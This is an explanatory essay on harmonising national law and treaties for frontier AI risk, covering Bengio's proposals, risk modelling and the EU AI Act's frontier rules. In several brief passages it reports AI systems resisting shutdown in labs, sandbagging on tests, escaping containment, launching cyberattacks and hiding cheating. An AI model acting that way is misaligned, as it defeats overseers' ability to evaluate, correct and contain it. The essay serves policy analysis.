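# Frontier AI risk: harmonising national law and international agreements

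## Frontier AI risk, national law and international agreements: the basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. Very few organisations can build one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reproduces figures showing that developers in the United States made 64.5% of the AI models counted as notable in 2024, and developers in China made 24.2%. But the people who use these models or could be harmed by them live everywhere. A government may therefore have to deal with damage from a model it never tested, made by a developer it has no authority over. Some governments have passed laws about this, many have signed declarations, and researchers have drafted treaties.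 Harmonisation means bringing different countries' rules close enough together that one set of practices can satisfy them all.

Governments and researchers do not agree on which AI systems count as frontier AI. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body with contributors from several continents, defines the term by capability alone in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Its definition sets no numerical threshold and includes the leading models and the software agents and robots built on them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses the term for the models trained with the most computation to date. Computation gives lawyers a quantity to measure, but a definition based on capability keeps up better with the technology.

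### Three families of severe risk

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has done much to establish the usual list of frontier AI risks. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names destructive chaos from weak actors, loss of control to rogue AIs, and concentration of power among strong actors.

Misuse, the "chaos" on that list, means deliberately using a model to do harm. The evidence is strongest for hacking, where AI companies' own security analyses show that criminals and state-linked groups are using the tools. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons. The scale of that danger in practice remains poorly understood,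 according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Evidence of this risk comes largely from laboratories, where AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said in the press release issued with its report (United Nations, 2026) that there is currently no scientific guarantee against a catastrophe as AI grows more capable, whether the AI acts by itself or people misuse it.

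Concentration of power would remain a danger even if owners could control every model. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Bengio warned of people who would use controllable AI for economic, political or military dominance. The United Nations panel notes that the technology is already concentrated, with the United States holding about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

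Other lists group the risks differently. Bengio and colleagues sort them into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. The World Internet Conference uses five categories, none of which is concentration of power. Laws built around testing models are poorly suited to that risk. A tester can find out whether a model writes working malware, but not how dangerous concentrated power is, because that depends on who owns the model and who can restrain the owner.

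### Measuring risk

In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Risk assessment means identifying the harms a model could cause and estimating the likelihood and severity of each, though regulators and developers often measure something easier instead.

Training computation, or "compute", is the easiest thing to measure. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, and legislators have set it at different levels. Thresholds are attractive because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been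 trained or even released. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and it is becoming a weaker one. Developers now also improve their models by letting them calculate for longer while answering, and a count of training FLOP doesn't include that computation.

A capability evaluation measures danger more directly by testing whether a model can do something harmful, such as help make a weapon or break into a network. The results can understate a model's abilities because testers may give it fewer attempts or worse tools than a determined user would. Some models can also recognise a test and underperform on it, which researchers call sandbagging.

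Even a perfectly accurate score would not be an estimate of risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model and not as its output: a score has no units of harm and carries no probability that anyone will come to harm. The missing pieces are easiest to see in the equation that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use for deliberate attacks. Written out, it is roughly

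expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, a hundred criminal groups each attempt ten ransomware attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim half a million dollars. That makes 20 successes and 10 million dollars of damage a year. If a new model doubles the chance of success to 4%, damage rises to 20 million. If the model is also cheap and open to all, and the number of groups grows to three hundred, damage rises to 60 million. The model's score on a hacking test is the same in both cases. A developer can therefore change the risk a good deal without changing that score, by checking who its customers are.

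Murray and colleagues first estimate the damage that attackers would do without AI, to isolate what the model adds (50 million dollars in the last case above). They ask experts for ranges instead of single figures, then draw from those ranges at random many times to get a spread of possible outcomes. This is much better than a score alone, because later events could refute the estimate. It also depends heavily on expert judgement, since few recorded harms can be traced to AI. The problem is worst for loss of control, where Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that relevant historical data is absent. They also warn that a number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

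### Managing risk

Risk management is the cycle of assessing a risk, deciding how much of it is acceptable, reducing the rest and checking the result. Assessment provides the facts, or the best available guess at them, but someone still has to choose how much risk to accept.

In American aviation, the regulator decides how much risk is acceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Frontier AI has no comparable standard. Leading developers each write their own safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the company tracks, at what level it acts and what it then does. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Developers choose the levels themselves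 and mostly define them by a model's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 9% for its risk modelling method and criticised its minimal detail on how the company determines probability and severity.

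Safeguards are the means of bringing risk below the acceptance level. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, vet users, or release the model in stages to small groups. Several of these safeguards stop working if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it run), because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

An incident report is a notice to an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event with actual consequences, such as injury or property loss, which excludes near misses. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues includes them, because it also covers failures and misuse that were only potentially harmful. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% (at most seven) have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and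 sharing near misses.

The strongest tool is the power to stop a release. Belfield describes a "release gate", at which a regulator reviews independent test results and can authorise the model, order more tests or demand further safeguards. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would do much of the testing (some now have "security" in their names instead of "safety"). A regulator needs a defensible reason to use this power, so the difficulties of measurement apply here too.

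### How a rule crosses a border

A treaty is a binding agreement between states, and in most cases it puts no direct duty on companies. In the United Kingdom, for instance, a treaty changes nobody's domestic obligations until Parliament passes a statute to implement it. Some constitutions, including the Dutch one, let courts apply suitable treaty provisions without that step, but the state must still name a regulator, set penalties and give inspectors a right of entry. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is typical, each member state must forbid people and firms on its territory to do what the convention forbids to states, and must back the ban with criminal law. The United States did this with an implementing act in 1998. A treaty on frontier AI without such statutes would bind states but not the private companies that hold most frontier models.

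States that rely on each other's statutes will want verification, which means using inspections or technical methods to check that a state or developer does what it has promised. Proposed treaties differ widely on who would do the checking.

Soft law consists of declarations, codes and commitments that guide conduct but are not legally binding. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Soft law is quick to make and easy to revise, but courts will not enforce it. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish technical standards, which are detailed specifications for tasks such as running a test or securing a computer system. Like soft law, these standards are voluntary, unless a statute or contract makes them compulsory. *Position* (2026) argues that AI governance needs such standards alongside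 law, with descriptions of risk in a shared, machine-readable format.

A jurisdiction with a large market can regulate foreign developers without their governments' consent. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so a Californian or Chinese developer that wants European customers has to comply. This leverage depends on the developer wanting to sell there, so it is much weaker for models that are never put on the market. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

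### Four degrees of fit

People who call for harmonisation can mean different things by it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that countries need laws structured so that AI models, services and proofs of compliance can move between them, but that these laws need not be identical.

Aviation illustrates several ways to align national rules. When an airliner registered in Japan lands in Canada, the Chicago Convention of 1944 requires Canada to accept Japan's certificate that the aircraft is airworthy, provided that Japan's requirements are at least as strict as the minimum standards set under the convention. A minimum standard is a level that every country's law must reach and may exceed. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one authority accepts another's test or approval instead of repeating it. Without mutual recognition, Canada could insist on its own inspection even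 if both countries met the minimum standards. If there were no minimum standards either, the two countries might share only their terms. They would mean the same thing by "airworthy" and fill in the same form, but apply different limits. At the other extreme, EU member states have identical rules for much of aviation safety because the same regulations apply directly in each.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits national aviation authorities, which oversee the airlines. Some proposals for AI build on this model with jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies that a country's regulation meets agreed standards but does not certify firms.

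When one country recognises another's assessment of an AI model, it matters whether it accepts only the test results or also the approval based on them. A safety institute might accept a foreign finding that a model can help a novice grow a virus, but not the foreign government's view that the remaining risk is tolerable. Its country would then avoid repeating the test but still decide for itself how much risk to accept.

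### Why harmonise, and why not

One argument for harmonisation is that developers can escape strict rules by moving to another country. The argument is weaker when they still want to sell in the country or region they left, since a company that relocates from Paris to Dubai must still follow European law when it sells in Europe. But it still holds for models that a company uses only internally and for weights that anyone can download.

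Duplicated testing is a more everyday complaint. *Position* describes divergent AI rules as a trade barrier that weighs most on small and medium-sized firms. That is plausible for firms that build products on top of frontier models, but less so for the developers of those models, who already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training and can afford to take a test twice. The better reason to share tests may be a shortage of testers. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so in practice they would have no evaluation unless they relied on someone else's.

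Countries may also compete by weakening their rules. A government that delays its own developers for safety may fall behind one that does not, and Bengio and colleagues note that this trade-off is sharpest when a country believes others are not taking comparable measures. Common minimum standards would help, provided each country can see that the others are keeping to them, but making the rules identical would add little.

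The case for letting national rules differ starts with how little is known about which rules work. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. That uncertainty is a reason for countries to try different rules and compare the results. Any mistake in a single global rule would also apply everywhere. If every country had tied all its legal duties to one figure for training compute, the shift towards using more computation when a model answers would have opened the same gap in every legal system at once. Mutual recognition carries some of the same risk, because a country that accepts another's test is exposed to whatever that test misses.

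Societies also differ in their values. Laboratory research cannot determine how much risk a society will accept in return for, say, faster medical research, and Bengio and colleagues expect acceptable levels of risk to vary between regions. But a country that accepts a high risk of a pandemic also exposes its neighbours to that risk. Local choice is easiest to defend where the harm would stay local, and the harm from severe misuse or loss of control would often cross borders.

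## Bengio's argument for national rules and a treaty

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for research that led to today's AI. Since 2023 he has been asking governments to regulate the technology, first in the US Senate and more recently at the United Nations Security Council. He wants national laws and a treaty together. Reduced to its steps, his argument runs:

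1. Harm from frontier AI crosses borders, so one country's rules cannot contain it.
2. Only states can compel firms, so a treaty without national law behind it does nothing.
3. Competition punishes a country that regulates alone, so the minimum standard must be common to all.

If all this is right, every country with frontier developers needs its own law, and a treaty must set minimum standards for those laws. The argument is good, but each step holds much better for some countries and rules than for others.

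### What he asked the Senate for

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI can do major harm only under certain conditions, which he grouped into four factors that governments can influence. Access means who may work with powerful systems, and under whose oversight. He wanted AI licences on the same principle that allows very few people to fly a passenger jet. Misalignment is the gap between what people intend and what the system does. He compared it to a contractor who follows the wording of a contract but defeats its purpose, and he proposed independent audits and a ban on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe. Raw intellectual power depends on algorithms, data and computation, so he proposed that developers be required to register any advanced model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Scope of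 actions is what the system can affect. An AI that controls weapons can do far more damage than one that runs a building's heating, and Bengio wanted limits on what highly capable systems can do on the internet.

A government doesn't have to succeed on all four. An inspector can check whether a model has an internet connection, even though nobody can yet reliably check whether it is aligned.

Bengio proposed that countries agree on minimum standards, that domestic regulators enforce them, and that commercial barriers put pressure on countries that held out. He also called for a treaty and a UN agency akin to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and cited a proposal for jurisdictional certification. The nuclear comparison suits this split between international and national roles quite well, because IAEA inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, while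 national regulators license the reactors. It suits the technology less well, because uranium, unlike an AI model, can be weighed and cannot be copied.

That December, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) added that developers should carry the burden of proof. A regulator would treat a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer had shown otherwise, as with a new drug. The regulator would also hold a one-way off-switch in case the evidence proved wrong. Bengio wanted international agreements to "harmonize such regulations across the globe", and suggested that they might shut non-signatories out of the AI supply chain.

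### Harm that crosses borders

Few people dispute that the harm can cross borders. The internet has no strong national borders, as Bengio reminded the senators, and neither computer viruses nor biological ones stop at a frontier. How much one country can do about it depends on how much frontier AI is developed there. American and Chinese developers made almost nine in ten of the notable models of 2024, so a strict American law would cover a large part of the world's frontier AI by itself, while an equally strict Canadian law would cover very little. The claim that national rules cannot contain the harm is therefore close to true for Canada but much weaker for the United States, since American law would fail mainly against Chinese models and against weights that somebody had already published or stolen.

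Countries without leading developers can still use access to their markets as leverage. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the bloc's AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). But market access gives little leverage over models that are not for sale, and developers have already lost control of some of those. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unreleased research system (Fortune, 2026).

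A foreign government may not even be able to examine such a model. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models until 11 October 2026. Britain could have made early access a condition of selling to British customers, but it needed the American government's consent to examine models that stay in the laboratory.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has argued that the recent security incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk. Even if he is right, much of the case for cooperation remains, because a badly built test environment in California can let a model get into a computer in Lyon whether or not the model has dangerous goals. His view matters more for how strict the common rules need to be.

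### Who can compel a developer

Voluntary commitments are the obvious alternative to law, and AI companies have made many of them. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, about a call for international limits that Bengio co-signed, cites research finding that companies follow through on such promises only about 52% of the time. This average doesn't show whether companies kept the important promises or the easy ones. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which also has no formal enforcement mechanism.

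Courts and insurers can also put pressure on a developer, but a court needs a law to apply, and a company may not insure against a catastrophe unless it is required to. Bengio therefore has good reason to ask for mandatory rules.

He is also mostly right that a treaty alone would not bind private companies, but it would bind governments in their own projects. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio (2023) names military bodies among the organisations that may skimp on safety under competitive pressure. A domestic regulator rarely has much power over its own country's army, so if the most dangerous systems end up in military laboratories, the treaty will matter more than the national laws.

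Bengio also wants laws that can change quickly. His example in the July testimony was Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in which Parliament would have set high-level objectives and left the detailed duties to regulation. The bill died in January 2025, when the government prorogued Parliament. Flexible laws make harmonisation harder, because two countries could pass the same statute and then adopt different regulations under it. To prevent that, a treaty would need a standing body that updates the common standards as often as national regulators update theirs.

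### The price of going first

How much a country loses to competitors by regulating alone depends on the rule. One country can require developers to report incidents without losing much, because reporting involves some paperwork and some embarrassment. Requiring them to prove safety before training might delay them by months, so a minimum standard shared between countries matters a great deal for that rule.

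In July 2026 more than 1,250 AI researchers, including developers' own employees, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. ACS reported that they warned that the world has no technical or governance tools for slowing frontier development as a whole. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they want to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but do not want a pause. That is what one would expect if each company were afraid to slow down alone.

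Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported on 1 December that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI. Safety experts objected that the legislation would still allow dangerous progress. Given Bengio's argument, we would expect a chief executive to ask for a law that also binds his competitors, although a leading company could also gain from a rule that slows less advanced competitors.

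In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026, Bengio did not accept that competition leaves companies no choice. "The race is not a law of nature", he told the Council. The companies had said they would slow down if they could, and he said they can. This is in slight tension with his case for a treaty, because competition is a weaker reason for shared minimum rules if companies can stop racing whenever they like. But he added that nobody should count on them to stop, so a treaty may be necessary because companies are unwilling to slow down, even if they are able to.

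Governments are a harder case, and whether a treaty would hold between two rivals depends on how dangerous they believe the race to be. Take an invented example in which a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 to each country. Its probability is 10% if both countries race, 8% if only one does and 2% if both hold back. Being alone in the lead is worth 5 to the leader and costs the other country 5. One country's expected losses are then:

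| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Country races** | 10 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| **Country holds back** | 8 + 5 = 13 | 2 |

A country that expects its rival to race does better to race too, losing 10 rather than 13. But if it is confident that the rival will hold back, it does better to hold back as well, losing 2 rather than 3. In this situation a treaty with good verification is enough, because neither side wants to break it as long as the other keeps it.

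Now suppose that both governments think the danger is half as great, with probabilities of 5%, 4% and 1%. Racing alone then brings an expected gain of 1, while mutual restraint brings an expected loss of 1. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Inspectors could still detect a violation, but only a penalty worth more than 2 would deter one.

When Bengio calls the competition a race in which everyone loses, he assumes that governments see it roughly as the table shows it, though he knows they may not. In his blog post *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he worried that governments would fear an adversary's supremacy more than a loss of control, because the first danger is familiar and the second sounds speculative.

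In December 2023, Bengio had suggested exclusion from the AI supply chain as a penalty. This could work on a country that buys its advanced chips abroad, since very few companies make them. It is much less credible against the United States, because so much of the world's AI computing power is located there that countries excluding it would mostly cut themselves off from the computing power they need. Exclusion also gives a country a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors would see less of.

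### Rivals who cheat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no verification measures, and the Soviet Union signed it and ran a weapons programme anyway. Sceptics expect countries to break an AI treaty in the same way. Bengio says a treaty can succeed only if the parties have a common interest and a way to verify compliance, and he concedes that verification is a particular problem for AI because software is easy to modify and hide.

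Bengio proposes that manufacturers build advanced chips to run only code approved by an authority that the parties choose together. This would be practical to enforce because there are few companies in the supply chain. He says the scheme could fail if somebody finds a way to train models with a tiny fraction of today's computation, since anyone cheating would no longer need the controlled chips. It also depends on good security at the laboratories, because anyone who steals the weights of a finished model can adapt it cheaply on older chips.

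Hardware controls would therefore catch a large secret training run but miss much else. The authority would be hard to set up because it would decide which code may run on other countries' most valuable machines, a power that the United States and China would be reluctant to grant.

Agreement on what national laws should contain may be easier. In a 2023 joint statement that does not bind their governments, Chinese and Western scientists recommended that each country require registration of models above a capability threshold, have independent auditors examine frontier developers, and track AI incidents. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

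### Proving safety in advance

When the evidence about a frontier model is inconclusive, as it often is, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Bengio's rule, the developers that added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 would have had to show a regulator that those safeguards were good enough. He also likes that the rule would give developers a reason to pay for safety research, whereas they have little reason to look for faults if the government has to find them.

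Nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe, which is where the comparison with drugs fails. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them dies of it, statisticians can be 95% confident that it kills fewer than one in 1,000 similar patients. (The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients.) To show with the same confidence that a model causes disaster less than once in a million uses, a developer would need three million trials without a disaster. The trials would also have to resemble real use, including use by people trying to do harm. That condition is very hard to meet when models recognise a test and behave differently in it.

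Bengio wrote in December 2023 that safety may never be perfectly guaranteed, which is why he wanted several layers of defence. He also asked for scientific evidence that a system is "sufficiently safe", but somebody still has to decide what "sufficiently" means. If it is read loosely, many test results would satisfy the regulator and little would change, while a strict reading would currently amount to a ban on the most capable models.

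Bengio seems willing to accept a ban. In his July testimony, he wanted strict requirements or bans on highly advanced AI built with methods such as reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, until there was clear evidence of safety. Leading developers now use reinforcement learning routinely. He later signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" (quoted in CyberScoop) that it can be done safely.

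Bengio thinks scientific uncertainty is a reason for caution when so much is at stake, while some critics say the science is too uncertain to justify national rules or a treaty. He points to a survey from December 2023 in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%, which he considers far too high to dismiss. He admits that such numbers are subjective and cannot drive policy alone. His stronger argument is that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, and nobody knows when the dangerous systems will arrive. But caution can also delay the benefits of AI. Bengio would accept finding the cure for cancer a bit later, but a reader who thinks the probability of extinction-level harm is 0.05% may not.

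The evidence for his view has since grown stronger. Early in 2026 he said, in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year. In September he told the Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. Those events are strong evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of their systems, but much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction.

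Differences over the burden of proof would also hinder mutual recognition. One country might approve a model because its testers found no problem, while another might approve a model only when the developer has shown that it is safe. These approvals mean different things, even if both regulators read the same test results. Before the countries could accept each other's approvals, negotiators would have to agree on who carries the burden and how much evidence is enough. Bengio has been much clearer about the first question than the second.

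His off-switch raises a similar difficulty. He would give it to "the regulator", but one model can serve customers in dozens of countries. An American official who switched off a model might also cut off a hospital in Oslo that relied on it.

### Licences and concentrated power

Bengio himself raised one objection to licensing. If only a few laboratories are allowed to work with the most dangerous systems, the people who control those laboratories may end up with far too much power. Rules meant to prevent misuse and loss of control would then worsen the third danger on his list, the concentration of power.

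He has suggested several remedies. In July 2023 he wanted a substantial share of the licensed organisations to be obliged to spread the benefits, through public funding or public-interest goals. By December he was proposing several government-funded, non-profit frontier laboratories in different liberal democracies. They would share their results, so that if one laboratory's AI went rogue, the others could help defend against it. He has also suggested that governments could force companies to give board seats to independent scientists and representatives of civil society and the international community. Bengio also co-wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which returns to the idea of countries building advanced AI jointly.

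Public laboratories would need a great deal of money to act as a counterweight to the leading developers. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build trustworthy AI, has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That is a lot for a research institute, but far less than a leading developer's budget.

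A network of liberal democracies also leaves out China, whose signature the treaty needs. Bengio would forbid the network's laboratories from seeking military or economic dominance and have them coordinate with a globally representative body that sets safety standards for every country. Chinese officials might still see the network as a group of rival countries.

Licensing would also restrict open publication of weights, which many people regard as the best check on large companies. Bengio thinks a regulator, not the company's chief executive, should decide whether a powerful model's weights are made public. National rules are weakest here, because once one country lets a developer publish, every other country's refusal is pointless. If a treaty could set only one common rule, a rule on releasing dangerous weights would be a strong candidate.

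### From the Senate to the Security Council

Much of what Bengio asked of the Security Council in September 2026 was familiar. He said developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe to train, and later that it is safe to deploy. He also said frontier AI should require a licence, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do.

Bengio's demand for compulsory liability insurance was newer. In his 2023 testimony he had mentioned liability only as one incentive among others. An insurer that must pay for damage has a reason to inspect its clients and charge reckless ones more. But insurers set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has few. Nuclear law is also an imperfect model. Many countries cap what a reactor's operator has to pay, partly because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents.

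He also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. If an agent escaped from a test and explored a stranger's server without doing any damage, the World Internet Conference's definition would probably exclude the incident, while a definition that covers potential harm would include it. If a shared registry used both definitions, a country that reported such incidents would look more dangerous than one that left them out.

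In his speech, Bengio did not mention some of his 2023 proposals, including an agency like the IAEA, a compute threshold and the exclusion of non-signatories. His 2023 treaty was to cover fairness as well as safety, whereas in New York he concentrated on systems that could cause large-scale harm, a narrower subject and probably an easier one to negotiate. Only a week earlier, he had still been comparing AI to nuclear weapons, telling AFP that it needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. But the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto, would have been an odd place to threaten countries that refuse to sign. In October he and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote about the subject in *The Economist*.

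On 13 October Bengio and Hinton joined around 400 scientists from 34 countries in an open letter with a much smaller request, for an international body that would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents. Developers would at first keep advanced models isolated from outside networks, under independent oversight. The signatories wanted companies to adopt strict standards immediately while governments worked on more formal arrangements. In the terms of the 2023 testimony, the request is almost entirely about scope of actions. It avoids the hardest part of the burden of proof, because a tester can find out whether a model reached an outside network without knowing the model's goals.

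Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, adds that developers would report every security incident involving a containment failure, and that the reports would eventually become public. A body that sets standards and keeps a registry cannot compel companies to report, so national legislators would still have to require it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a more ambitious international "technology stability board" that would itself regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models. Bengio's 2023 plan left enforcement to domestic regulators.

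## The European Union: binding duties for the largest models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, put into law much of what Bengio asked the US Senate for in 2023. Developers must notify a regulator of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, test it for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. The regulator can take the model off the market. Bengio helped write the detailed rules. But the Act does not require developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, so they make the first decision about whether its risk is acceptable.

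Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, and the frontier rules are part of one short chapter on general-purpose models. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2025. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 12 to 16 months. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment did not roll back any rules already in force, so the frontier rules still apply.

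### Which models the Act covers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, according to its fact page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". In the Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, these are mainly models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them.

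Belfield estimates that OpenAI used twice that amount of compute to train GPT-4. A developer that matched GPT-4's compute today would therefore fall under the frontier rules even if its model was years behind the frontier. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still contains the original figure.

The threshold mainly determines who bears the burden of proof. Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can be due well before training ends. The developer may include arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that these arguments must rest on the model's capabilities. If they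 don't persuade the Commission, the model stays covered. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, as in Bengio's approach, but for whether the model needs regulating rather than whether it is safe.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, the criteria include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. Designation could catch a model whose abilities come from long computation while answering, which a count of training FLOP misses, but only if someone notices the model first. After designation, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for reassessment and must give new reasons.

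### From four duties to a release decision

Article 55, reproduced from the amended text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, puts four extra duties on developers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. The Act describes each duty in about a sentence. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands these duties into ten commitments, which developers may adopt voluntarily.

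Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is much better at hacking than its last one. If the developer follows the Code, its managers will have approved a safety framework at least two weeks before the release. The framework must forecast when the developer will reach its next level of risk, which gives the regulator some warning.

The developer then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others in a broader list, which includes concentration of power only as an example. The developer writes scenarios for each risk. In this case, one might describe a criminal gang using the model to find flaws in hospital software.

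To analyse the scenarios, the developer gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how each harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. This is close to what Touzet and colleagues recommend. But the Code also allows an estimate as loose as "moderate", so one developer could submit a probability distribution of damage in euros and another a single word. The regulator would struggle to compare them.

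Next the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. It divides each of the four compulsory risks into measurable tiers, defined at least partly by capability, and one tier must be above any the model has reached. For hacking, a lower tier might be finding common flaws in small programs, and a higher one breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The developer must add a safety margin, because its tests may have understated the model's abilities or its safeguards may fail. It must also justify the tiers, but it chooses them itself. The Code's main weakness is that it sets no numerical limit like the one in American aviation, so the regulator can challenge a developer's reasoning but has no limit of its own to enforce.

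If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the whole assessment. On paper, the Code applies this rule to further development and the company's own use of the model as well as to sales. Security must be good enough to stop insiders, which may include AI models. It must also stop outside criminals equal to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

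By the time of release, the developer must give a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. The developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. It must also include test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that officials can read what the model actually did. The office can let a developer that acts in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as the office receives the central justification on time. The model may then already have millions of users when officials first see the test results.

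Developers may redact parts of the report if their own country's national security laws require it. If the American government classified a finding about a model's usefulness for nuclear weapons, for example, the AI Office might receive a report that omits the most serious danger, even with full agreement on test methods.

After release the developer must monitor the model and give some independent testers free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. If something goes wrong, the Code sets these deadlines for a first incident report:

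| Harm that the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in an incident. A company that detects incidents slowly can therefore report them long after they occur and still meet the deadline. A near miss doesn't trigger the deadline, but it may require the developer to revise its report on the model.

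### What a signature changes

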